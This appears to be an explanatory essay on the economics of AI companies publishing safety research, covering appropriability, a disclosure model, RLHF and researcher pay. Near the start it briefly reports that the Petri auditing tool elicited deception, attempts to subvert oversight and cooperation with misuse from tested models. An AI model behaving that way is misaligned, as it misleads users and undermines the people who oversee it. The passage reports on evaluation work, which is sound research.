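# Why AI companies publish and open-source safety research

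## The puzzle of giving safety research away

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm through misuse, accidents or goals their makers did not intend. Companies that build these systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, do much of this research. They pay for the staff and computing time, then publish many of the results, so anyone, including a direct competitor, can use them for free. Companies in other industries publish research too. *Do Firms Publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) looked at 2,500 of the world's biggest corporate spenders on research and development and found that 84% had contributed to at least one scientific publication between 2011 and 2015.

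A recent case from AI is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. Petri automates testing that is slow to do by hand. A researcher supplies an instruction describing a situation, AI agents play it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcripts and flags the risky ones for a human to read. Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 instructions and elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

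Anthropic put Petri's code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, where anyone can download it, including rivals. It also kept spending on the tool. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and better ways to keep a model from noticing the test. By then, the UK government's AI Security Institute had used Petri in its own research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the company passed development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, along with a third version of the software.

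Anthropic needed Petri for its own work. Mitchell reports that the company says it has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may well justify the cost of building Petri, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic released it when it could have kept it in-house. Releasing it meant extra work on documentation and upkeep, and it saved competitors the trouble of building their own.

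### What companies release, and what the law makes them release

How much work a rival saves depends on the form of the release. A paper describes a method and its results, ideally in enough detail for another team to repeat the work. A blog post usually has less detail and no outside review, but a company can publish it as soon as it likes. Code saves a rival from having to rebuild the software. *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity made its "sandbox" open source in October 2026. The company says the software can keep AI agents contained. A dataset, such as Petri's collection of test instructions, saves a rival from having to write or gather the examples.

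Model weights, the trained parameters of a model, can save a rival the most work, because whoever downloads them skips the training. Meta's safety filter Llama Guard and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a kit for studying what happens inside a model, were both released as weights. Safety policies save a rival the least work. In these documents, a company names the dangers it tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. A competitor can copy the wording but gets nothing it can run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

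Some of this disclosure is now required by law. California's SB 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for safety policies, so compliance can be enough to explain why a company publishes one. But no law required Anthropic to release Petri, and voluntary releases like that one still need explaining.

### Why knowledge is hard to keep and hard to sell

The standard account of the problem goes back to the economist Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), by the economist Kenneth Arrow, gave the argument its general form.

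Arrow started from the fact that information can cost a lot to produce but very little to copy, and that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Once a finding exists, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it for no more than the cost of passing it on. But a firm that expects to give its findings away has no revenue from them to cover its costs, so it has little reason to do the research.

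Selling the finding does not solve this. The first buyer can reproduce the information and destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes patents, copyright and secrecy as ways for firms to protect knowledge, but each gives only partial protection. Arrow imagined someone who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, and also the next inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery. No workable patent law covers all of that. Secrecy is incomplete too, because using information productively reveals some of it, and employees take what they know to new jobs.

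Economists call the fraction of a research project's value that the paying firm can keep the project's *appropriability*, and they call benefits to others who did not pay *spillovers*. Suppose a project has total value *V*, cost *c* and appropriability *a*. Society gains whenever *V* > *c*, but the firm gains only when *aV* > *c*, so research whose value lies between *c* and *c*/*a* is worth doing but goes unfunded. If the firm keeps a tenth of the value, a project has to be worth more than ten times its cost before the firm will pay for it.

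Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, and that the shortfall will be worst in basic research, because its output is used only as an input to further research. Nelson had reached a similar conclusion by starting from science. In the abstract of his later *Reflections*, he summarized his view that basic research makes possible an often large range of later inventions that nobody can predict, so its results ought to be public.

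Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of this after nearly half a century but made two corrections. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic science, and the courts had since allowed patents on isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also come to think that "market failure" was too narrow an explanation, because treating university science as a remedy for something markets do badly leaves out how scientific communities work and what their members expect of one another. The second correction is relevant to AI companies, which hire many of their researchers from those communities.

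The theory predicts too little research rather than none. Kiesling (2006), an economist, complained that her colleagues often overlook that a firm will supply one more unit of a public good if its own benefit exceeds the cost, regardless of who else benefits for free. Even when *a* is tiny, *aV* can exceed *c*. So a company that funds and publishes safety research is not a counterexample to Arrow. The important questions are how large the private return is and whether it covers expensive research as well as the cheap and convenient kind.

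Safety research also loses value in a way that Arrow's metal does not, because many of the people who benefit are not the company's customers. Even if a company kept a safety method secret from every rival, it would struggle to charge for much of that benefit. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images of a real person made without consent. The victim may never have dealt with the company whose model produced the image. If a better safeguard prevents the image, the person it protects pays nothing and probably never finds out. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They add that developers who delay a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious ones.

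Developers can capture more of the benefit from some safety research than from others. A business that gives AI agents access to its files has a reason to want them contained, and it can pay for that. Liability law could also make developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause, although Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law suits general-purpose AI. Developers probably capture the least benefit from research on harms to people who aren't their customers and on risks that may be years away.

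### Five incentives to publish

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest catalogue of what firms get from publishing. It covers 164 studies of publishing by firms, found by sifting 7,805 records from a database of journal articles and following up references. Rotolo and colleagues searched the full texts sentence by sentence for explanations of why firms publish and sorted these into five incentives. Many of the studies discuss more than one.

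| Incentive | Share of the 164 studies that discuss it | How publishing helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to outside knowledge and resources | 35.4% | Shows that the firm accepts the norms of open science; prompts others to do related research; encourages competitors and suppliers to share |
| Attracting and keeping researchers | 33.5% | Lets staff prove their ability and build networks; can lower wages; gives managers a measure of performance |
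| Supporting patent strategy | 20.7% | Stops others from patenting an invention; prolongs or discourages patent races; widens the reach of the firm's own patents |
| Building reputation | 26.8% | Shows discoveries and skills; makes it easier to raise money; spreads the firm's technical standards |
| Supporting commercialization | 17.1% | Draws attention to products; backs claims about them; helps with regulatory approval |
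| No incentive discussed | 42.1% | |

These percentages count how often scholars mention a motive, not how strongly it influences firms, so the review is more useful as a checklist than as a set of measurements. The evidence also comes largely from outside AI. About two thirds of the firm-level studies cover a single industry, typically pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, and the review covers only scientific papers, not code or model weights.

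Four of the five incentives apply fairly easily to AI safety, and the Petri release shows signs of at least three. One is the incentive to draw on outside knowledge. Anthropic conceded that its measures of model behaviour were incomplete and said it expected users to refine them or build new ones, so users would in effect be improving, unpaid, a tool the company relies on. The incentive involving researchers applies almost unchanged, since people who want to make a name in their field need work that others can see.

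Rotolo and colleagues stress that a journal's acceptance helps a firm's reputation by certifying its work to outsiders. A company blog post lacks that certification, but publishing the code partly makes up for this because sceptics can run it.

Releasing safety research can also support commercialization. Anthropic's announcement of a free testing tool included a chart of 13 models, five of them its own. On the measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores ran from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored about 0.15, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, so the announcement also showed Anthropic's product in a good light. Publishing is less closely tied to regulation in AI than in the drug industry, where, in one sample that Rotolo and colleagues cite, each newly approved drug came with about 19 publications and 23 patents. AI models mostly reach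 the market without a similar licensing step, so companies have more to gain from influencing future rules.

Patent strategy carries over least to AI safety research. It relies mainly on *defensive publishing*, in which a firm discloses an invention so that nobody else can claim it as new and patent it. In 1994, Merck put data on human gene sequences into the public domain, which kept others from patenting genes that Merck might need for its heart drugs. The tactic makes sense where a single patent can shut a firm out of a market, but it is hard to identify a safety method that gives its owner that much power over other AI developers. A patent on a training technique would also be difficult to enforce, since outsiders rarely see how a company trains its models, and the technique might be out of date before the patent expired. Defensive publishing might explain a paper about Petri, but it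 cannot explain the release of three versions of working software, because a written description is enough to block a patent.

The list of five incentives omits one possible benefit of sharing safety research. If a serious accident at one AI company would bring public anger or harsh regulation on all of them, each has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safer. Drug makers and chemical firms might recognize this reasoning.

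### Benefit and intention

None of this shows why a particular company published a particular result. Rotolo and colleagues point out that the incentives are not mutually exclusive, since one paper can both impress investors and attract recruits. Motives can also be non-commercial. Rotolo and colleagues list founders with an academic background among the factors that make a firm more likely to publish. Staff may publish because they think it is right, or because they enjoy it. Arrow also thought that motives other than money mattered in research, although he had universities, governments and private individuals in mind.

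Anthropic gave a public-spirited reason for releasing Petri. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it hoped to make such testing standard among all developers. That may be entirely sincere, even though Anthropic also gained from the release. A company can improve its reputation through work that its researchers would have insisted on publishing anyway, so the benefit does not prove a strategic motive, but the stated reason does not rule one out either.

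When Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, it gave up control of something it had paid for, as one would expect if it mainly wanted the tool to spread. But the handover may also benefit Anthropic, because rivals and governments are more likely to trust a test that no competitor controls, and a good score on a trusted test is worth more.

A company's reasons for publishing hardly affect the sum of its private returns, because a recruit or customer gained by accident counts as much as one gained by design. But they matter a great deal for predicting what the company will do when those returns shrink. A company that publishes for advantage will stop when the advantage disappears, while one that publishes from conviction may continue for as long as it can afford to. Releases that serve both motives are no help in distinguishing them. Better evidence comes from results that are against the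 company's interests to publish, such as an embarrassing finding about its best-selling model.

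## When publishing pays more than secrecy

A company with a safety result has already paid for the research, so the decision to publish depends only on what it would gain or lose from then on. The earlier decision to fund the research depends on whether the return will cover the cost. The same circumstance can affect the two decisions in opposite ways. For example, if rivals are about to make the same discovery, the company gives up little by publishing, but it also had little reason to fund the work.

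### A model of the two decisions

A simple model with seven quantities can be used to analyze each decision separately. The values in the last column are illustrative and can be read as millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *E* | Extra profit from being the only company with the result, beyond what the result is worth when everyone has it | 10 |
| *q* | Share of *E* that the company loses even if it stays silent, because rivals rediscover the result, hire its staff or hear of it through leaks | varies |
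| *B* | Side benefits of publishing, such as recruits, reputation, influence over rules and outside help | 4 |
| *C* | Cost of writing up and releasing the work | 0.5 |
| *D* | Harm to the company from disclosure, for instance because attackers learn how its defences work | 0.5 |
| *U* | Value of the result in the company's own products when everyone has it | 3 |
| *K* | Cost of the research | 8 |

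The company gets *U* whether or not it publishes, so *U* drops out of the comparison. Secrecy adds (1 − *q*)*E*. Publishing gives that up and adds *B* − *C* − *D* instead. A company that already has the result should therefore publish if

*B* − *C* − *D* > (1 − *q*)*E*.

Before the research starts, the company can still save *K*. It should go ahead only if *U* plus the better of the two options exceeds the cost:

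*U* + max(*B* − *C* − *D*, (1 − *q*)*E*) > *K*.

The left side is the company's total private return, the *aV* of the earlier formula broken into parts. In the example, publishing always adds 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3, and everything else depends on *q*.

| *q* | Secrecy adds | Publishing adds | A company with the result would | Total return | Worth a cost of 8? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | keep it secret | 11 | yes |
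| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | keep it secret | 7 | no |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | publish it | 6 | no |

When *q* is 0.8, most of the advantage will leak even if the company keeps the research secret, so it would rather publish and collect the side benefits. But its total return is 6 and the research costs 8, so a company that expected this would not do the research. When *q* is 0.2, the company does the research and keeps it secret. Companies that can't keep the advantage from their research to themselves are therefore more willing to publish what they have and less willing to fund more. This makes a long list of publications poor evidence that a company spends enough on safety research.

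With these numbers, no value of *q* leads a company both to pay for the research and to publish it, because a published result returns at most 6. If the research cost 5, the company would do it and publish it at *q* = 0.8, for a profit of 1. So if companies followed the model, the safety research they published would mostly be cheap to do, be useful in their own products or have unusually large side benefits. A company might also publish expensive research that it had started believing it was years ahead, if it then found a rival close behind and could no longer recover the money any other way.

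These quantities don't appear in a company's accounts, and *B* is especially hard to estimate. The model also leaves out timing. A company can use a result privately for a year, publish once most of the advantage has gone, and still get part of *E* and most of *B*.

### Human feedback as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It began as safety research and is now a standard step in making chatbots. OpenAI announced the method in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) as a step towards safe AI, arguing that a hand-written goal that is even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

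The 2017 version worked on video games and simulated robots. The AI system began by acting at random. Occasionally, a person watched two short clips of its behaviour and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the system learned by trial and error to behave in ways this model scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a scoring rule for the same trick by hand and got a less elegant flip.

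The model's condition for publishing was easy to meet in 2017, starting with *q*. No single company could have kept the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to itself, because the paper, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, had authors at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Employees also carry knowledge to new jobs, as Arrow pointed out. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown later helped found Anthropic, and Jan Leike left DeepMind and later took over the OpenAI team that worked on the method.

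*E* also looked small. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Publishing also had at least one visible side benefit, a chance to recruit, since OpenAI's announcement ended by inviting readers to join its safety team. DeepMind's researchers wanted others to copy them. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that safety research had to be open and collaborative if the best practices were to spread as widely as possible.

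The commercial value came later. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the first time OpenAI used its alignment research in a product. The company started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what users asked. Hired labellers wrote examples of good answers to customers' requests and ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, used its scores to adjust GPT-3, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

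The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. InstructGPT also invented facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. By January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers, OpenAI had made these models the default for developers who paid for access. The method made the product both safer and much more useful, so *U* turned out to be large.

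Rivals benefited too. Anthropic, Google and Meta all trained chatbots with human feedback or close variants of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the method and its descendants as still central to frontier systems, after extensive refinement by the companies that use them. Nobody has reliably measured this spillover. Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up overall AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and he thought somebody would eventually have developed the method anyway. A commenter on his post disagreed sharply, estimating that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable and attributing ChatGPT's success mostly to human feedback.

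Their dispute is largely about *q*. Christiano's view implies that secrecy would have delayed OpenAI's competitors only a little. The commenter replied that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on building more capable AI that had set up its own system for training with human feedback, and it had many of the same people. If that is right, most competitors still weren't using the method for their products years after it was published. They could read how it worked, but they also needed engineers who could make it work on large language models. According to Christiano, OpenAI itself had to build a lot of infrastructure to do so. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on requests from its customers, and a rival without customers could not get those from a paper.

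A company may keep some of its advantage for years after it publishes. The model may therefore overstate the loss from publishing, because it assumes that the company loses all of its advantage on the day of publication.

The human feedback case is much weaker evidence about the decision to invest. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so it had no shareholders expecting a return. Customers couldn't use an early version of InstructGPT until January 2021, about three and a half years later. People also discuss this case because the method succeeded. A proper test of whether companies do less safety research when they can capture little of its value would have to include the projects they turned down, and there is rarely a public record of those.

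### Bargaining between the company and its scientists

A company's researchers also have a say in what it publishes, and many of them want to publish more than their employer does. *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2017) treats disclosure as something a firm and a scientist bargain over along with pay.

Their 2013 working paper sets out the mathematics. The firm earns a profit Π if nobody imitates its product and a smaller profit π if somebody does. The scientist cares about the wage and about recognition from other scientists, and values each unit of disclosure at *b*. More disclosure, *d*, raises the probability of imitation, *F*. A higher wage simply moves money from one side to the other, so the two sides do best together by choosing the *d* that maximizes

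*bd* − *F*(*d*) × (Π − π).

The firm and the scientist keep adding detail to the publication as long as the scientist's gain from a little more is at least as large as the added risk of imitation multiplied by the profit at stake. Suppose an imitator would cost the firm $10 million, and a fuller description of the method would raise the chance of imitation by five percentage points. The extra detail costs the firm $500,000 on average. If the scientist values it at more than that, both sides can gain by publishing it and adjusting the wage. Gans and colleagues assume equal bargaining power, so if the risk of imitation stays the same, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the wage by 50 cents. The wage cannot fall below zero, since scientists usually can't afford to pay for their own jobs.

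The bargain differs from the two-decision model in three ways that matter for AI companies. Disclosure is a matter of degree, so a company can publish the idea behind a safety method and leave out the details that would help a competitor most. The scientist's wish to publish can also be enough on its own to lead a firm to publish. Gans and colleagues deliberately left out most of the other side benefits, such as easier access to academic research, and still found that firms would often publish. The two sides also strike their deal before the research begins. If a company promises its researchers the freedom to publish and later wants to keep a particular result secret, it has to break that promise.

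Gans and colleagues also found that, in their model, better patent protection usually leads to more publication, which seems to contradict the lesson about weak appropriability. If a patent blocks imitators, the firm can let its scientists publish without losing sales. With a perfect patent, publishing has no commercial cost, and the firm and the scientist agree to disclose everything. The firm must also reveal part of the invention to get a patent, so a paper about the same part reveals little more.

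The conflict goes away once we separate two kinds of protection. Secrecy protects a result only until the company publishes it, so when secrecy works well (a low *q*), it is a reason to stay silent. A patent goes on protecting the result after publication, so a strong patent makes openness cheap. The two-decision model can accommodate this with one more quantity, *r*, the share of secrecy's value that survives publication. The company now publishes if

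*B* − *C* − *D* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*E*.

In the earlier example, with *q* = 0.2, secrecy was worth 8 and the company kept its result secret. If *r* is 0.7, publishing costs the company only 2.4 of that 8 and brings in 3, so it publishes. Its total return of 11.6 also covers the research cost of 8. Protection this strong lets a company fund expensive research and still give the results away.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that firms publish more when they can protect their results. Drug companies, which rely on strong patents, publish a great deal. Gans and colleagues cite figures showing that from 1985 to 1997, scientists at Merck produced more than 10,000 publications, while scientists at the chip maker Intel produced 665. They also point to Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company that published 52 research articles in 1999. In 2000 and 2001, political statements and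 stricter requirements put the strength of gene patents in doubt, and from 2001 to 2004 the company published fewer than 40 articles a year. Rotolo and colleagues cite research that found firms more likely to publish where they could protect their results effectively and spillovers were low. This evidence is not conclusive, because Merck and Intel differ in much more than patents, and Human Genome Sciences could have published less for other reasons. In 2013, Gans and colleagues thought stronger protection was likely to make firms more open, but by 2017 they wrote only that it might.

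Patents do little to protect AI safety methods, but a developer's other assets may protect its profits when it publishes them. A frontier developer has computing power, customers, data and experienced staff that readers of its papers lack. If those assets bring in most of its profit, it can explain a safety technique in detail and lose few sales. A small start-up whose only asset is the technique could lose much more by publishing it. This would help to explain why some of the largest developers publish so much safety research, although nobody seems to have tested it directly.

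### Why companies may still spend too little

Even without publication, customers can capture the value of safety research they did not pay for. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analysed a market with only one AI developer, so no research passes between competing developers. The developer rents its model to several firms that compete with one another. In Tsoy's example, these firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

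In the model, the provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to pay for extra safety training of its own, and competes for customers. The provider suffers no direct loss from accidents, so it gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

The trouble is that the provider has to share that gain. It negotiates with each agency separately and gets only part of the value that its safety work creates. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but no single negotiation takes the benefit to the others into account. Tsoy's formulas show how large the shortfall can be when the agencies pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves. Let φ be the provider's bargaining power, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ρ measure how well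 its general safety training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks, on the same scale. Compared with the level that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and the agencies, the provider invests a fraction equal to

φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests only a quarter of the best amount, even though it keeps half of the gain. Each additional piece of training data is worth less than the one before, and because the provider keeps only half the gain, it stops collecting when the next piece is still worth twice its cost.

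Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot helps each of them take customers from the others. The provider's incentive to spend on safety grows with the number of agencies, since one round of safety training serves them all. If the provider does so much safety training that the agencies stop doing their own, competition between the agencies can even push the provider's spending above the best level for the industry.

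The analysis covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and it explicitly leaves out catastrophes. It focuses on a single provider and discusses competition only briefly, in an appendix. Its main measures of success count profits and what consumers get from the products, but not the harm that accidents do to consumers. The provider's incentive would be even weaker for harm to people outside the market, because they pay no fees.

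Trout considers competition between developers. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in his conclusion that insurance against AI catastrophes should be compulsory, but his diagnosis rests on standard economics. AI safety research produces methods and algorithms, and economists consistently find that intangible assets like these spill over to other firms more often than machines or buildings do. A company also has to pay for the research before it sells anything, and the cost is the same whether it later serves a thousand customers or a billion. When more companies share a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

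The argument applies more strongly to some safety research than to other kinds. Trout classes human feedback and methods derived from it largely as marginal improvements to established techniques, which companies have plenty of reason to fund because they can use them in their next product. He worries more about exploratory work, such as attempts to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the two-decision model, this work has a high *K* and an uncertain *U*, and a breakthrough would probably be easy for others to build on. Even a company that would gladly publish such a breakthrough has little commercial reason to look for one.

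Trout "strongly suspects" that this leads to too little exploratory research, and that level of confidence fits the evidence. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority than it does. The survey shows widespread concern, but it doesn't measure what companies spend or what the missing research would have been worth. Studies of pollution, where the same theory should apply, have given mixed results. One found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

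Companies could address spillovers by paying for the research together. In the example, a published result is worth 3 in each company's own products and the research costs 8. No company would pay for it on that basis alone, but three companies would gain 9 between them and could profitably split the cost. Competitors find this hard to arrange, so Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialized insurer. That insurer would bear the losses of all its clients, so it would benefit from a safety method whichever of them used it. Car insurers in the United States already jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and develops safety technology.

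Trout concedes that an insurer would not pay for research into speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its clients' existing products. He still regards public grants as essential for that research.

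## Recruiting and keeping researchers

Economists have measured recruiting more directly than any other side benefit of publishing. A company that lets its researchers publish gives them something besides a salary, since some enjoy taking part in open science and many need papers to get their next job. The company can then hire better people for the same money, hire the same people for less, or do some of each.

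For years, Apple kept its AI researchers' findings secret. In December 2016 it decided to open up its research, SiliconANGLE (2016) reported. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Apple's head of AI research, said the aim was to attract and keep the best people. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said that researchers assume they will publish because a scientist's career depends on intellectual impact. These statements show that employers think publishing matters to recruits. Economists have studied how much it matters by looking at what researchers will give up for it.

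### What biologists gave up in pay

The best-known attempt is the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which starts from two reasons why a firm might let its researchers take part in open science. Researchers may like it, in which case they should accept lower pay. It may also make them more productive, for instance by keeping them in touch with outside research, which should let them bargain for higher pay as a share of the extra profit.

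Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, her lecture slides on the subject, sets out Stern's wage equation. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

*w* = *γβ* + *γ*(*φp* − *α*)*S*.

Here *γ* is the researcher's ability, *β* is what a researcher of average ability is worth to a secretive firm, and *S* is 1 if the firm is open and 0 if it is not. Openness raises the researcher's output by *p*, of which the researcher gets a share *φ*, and *α* is the value the researcher places on openness. Open firms pay less whenever *α* exceeds *φp*. Ability multiplies every term because Stern assumed that the best scientists gain most from open science, where whoever is first gets most of the recognition.

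That assumption makes the discount hard to see in ordinary salary data. For example, suppose *β* = 150, *φp* = 20 and *α* = 50, all in thousands of dollars.

| Researcher | Salary at a secretive firm | Salary at an open firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average (*γ* = 1) | 150 | 120 |
| Outstanding (*γ* = 2) | 300 | 240 |

If open firms employ outstanding researchers at a salary of 240 and secretive firms employ average ones at 150, openness will seem to raise pay by 90 in a salary survey. But if a secretive firm would pay the same outstanding researcher 300, openness actually lowers that researcher's pay by 60. Only a comparison of both offers to the same person would show this.

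Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral job and had more than one job offer, which gave him 164 offers to 66 people. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue earlier research. Employers that allowed publishing offered lower salaries than others recruiting the same person, even after he left out universities. The difference did not appear when he compared offers across people. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the discount at roughly 20% for industry jobs that allow publishing.

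The sample of 66 biologists is small, although Stern found that people with several offers resembled those with one, and that the offers people turned down resembled those they took. The comparison controls for differences between people, but jobs with open employers might also have other advantages, such as a nicer location or shorter hours, for which researchers might accept lower pay. Stern's measure of openness also includes the freedom to continue one's own projects, so researchers may be accepting lower pay for that freedom as well as for the chance to publish.

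### The price of a publishing ban

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. They asked the candidates about hypothetical industry jobs that differed only in whether they allowed publishing, and calculated how much extra pay each person would need to accept a ban.

Harvard Business Review (2015) reported that the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, while 24% wanted nothing extra. Almost no salary would persuade some candidates to give it up. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give up publishing without extra pay.

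This spread matters more to an employer than the median does, because a secretive company can hire from the quarter of candidates who don't mind a publishing ban. If they were as good as the rest, a small company would lose nothing by imposing one. But Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those from top universities, put a higher price on publishing. A company that wants the strongest candidates will therefore have fewer indifferent ones to choose from.

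Those candidates still cost open firms more than other scientists do. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), an earlier paper based on 1,400 life scientists, found that abler scientists expected higher pay even if they could publish, and expected even more if they couldn't. So letting researchers publish saves a company only the extra premium it would otherwise pay its best hires.

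These are answers to a questionnaire, and people can misjudge how they would respond to a real offer. The survey's 18% is close to the discount that Sanders and Schneier give, which is reassuring, although neither figure comes from AI researchers.

In the two-decision model, this saving lowers *K*, the cost of the research, because the company pays its staff less from the day they start, before there is anything to publish. In the earlier example *K* was 8. If half of that were salaries, a ban on publishing at the median price would raise the total to 8.72. That difference is enough to determine whether a project that barely covers its cost is worth doing, but the saving would not justify a project that returns half of what it costs. The saving is also smaller where computing time makes up most of the cost.

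The saving also depends on the company's general policy on publishing, since recruits rarely know which papers they will write. Withholding one paper does little harm to the company's recruiting, unless its researchers take it as a sign that the policy is changing. A company can therefore keep most of the saving while withholding the results that rivals would find most useful.

### Does a tight labour market make AI companies publish more?

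In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Nur Ahmed tested whether AI companies publish to attract recruits. If they do, they should publish more when they are hiring, particularly in the fields they are hiring for. Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements, which show which firms were looking for AI staff and in which fields, with 1.1 million publications from the AI industry in the United States.

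Ahmed found that recruitment raised the number of AI papers, mainly in the fields with more demand for staff. In *The Big Reveal* (2022), an earlier account of the study, he reported that the link was strongest when firms needed highly skilled people such as PhD holders, who have the most bargaining power. He also found that the additional papers tended to be less commercially valuable. Firms seemed to be letting scientists publish while limiting what rivals could learn from the papers.

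A simpler explanation is that a firm expanding into a field does more research there and so has more to publish. To account for this, Ahmed used differences in firms' exposure to AI, assuming that exposure affects their demand for AI staff but does not directly affect their publications. That assumption is debatable, since a firm with a lot to gain from AI might do more AI research for that reason alone. But Ahmed also found that the shortage of scientists did not increase the number of projects that firms both patented and published. Those projects would probably have increased too if firms were just doing more research of every kind.

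This suggests that hiring pressure leads companies to publish safety research that gives competitors little commercial advantage. For example, a paper showing that a model can deceive its users may impress potential recruits without helping rivals sell their products. A company that publishes to recruit has less reason to share a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful, as human feedback did.

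### Has pay replaced publication?

Top salaries in AI have grown so much that the freedom to publish might now look like a minor perk. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The threshold for the top 1% of earners in industry rose from $595,000 to about $1.9 million a year, while the threshold in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options, so the real gap is probably wider.

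Researchers moved to industry for the money, and the share of them working there rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers grew much less over roughly the same period, from 27% to 32%. By these figures, the average industry researcher went from publishing about 40% as much as the average academic to about 22% as much. This is a rough calculation, because many papers have authors from both industry and academia.

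Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so they were more alike than researchers who left and researchers who stayed put would be. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the other group, and obtaining 530% more patents. The patent increase is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The chance of patenting at all rose by 6 percentage points. Earnings rose by 63% compared with those of the researchers who stayed in academia.

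That raise is more than three times what the median candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted in return for giving up publishing. The two figures come from different people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pay alone could persuade many academics to take a job where they publish less. It does not show that their employers stopped them from publishing, because a company may give researchers other work, whereas a university promotes them for papers.

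In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), Miserocchi, Noray and Wu found a similar drop using different data. Five years after joining one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM), researchers published about 57% fewer papers than researchers who had taken tenure-track university jobs. They estimate that this keeps about 1,050 AI papers a year out of the public record. They treat the estimate with caution, because researchers may publish unusually fast just before a move in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the drop.

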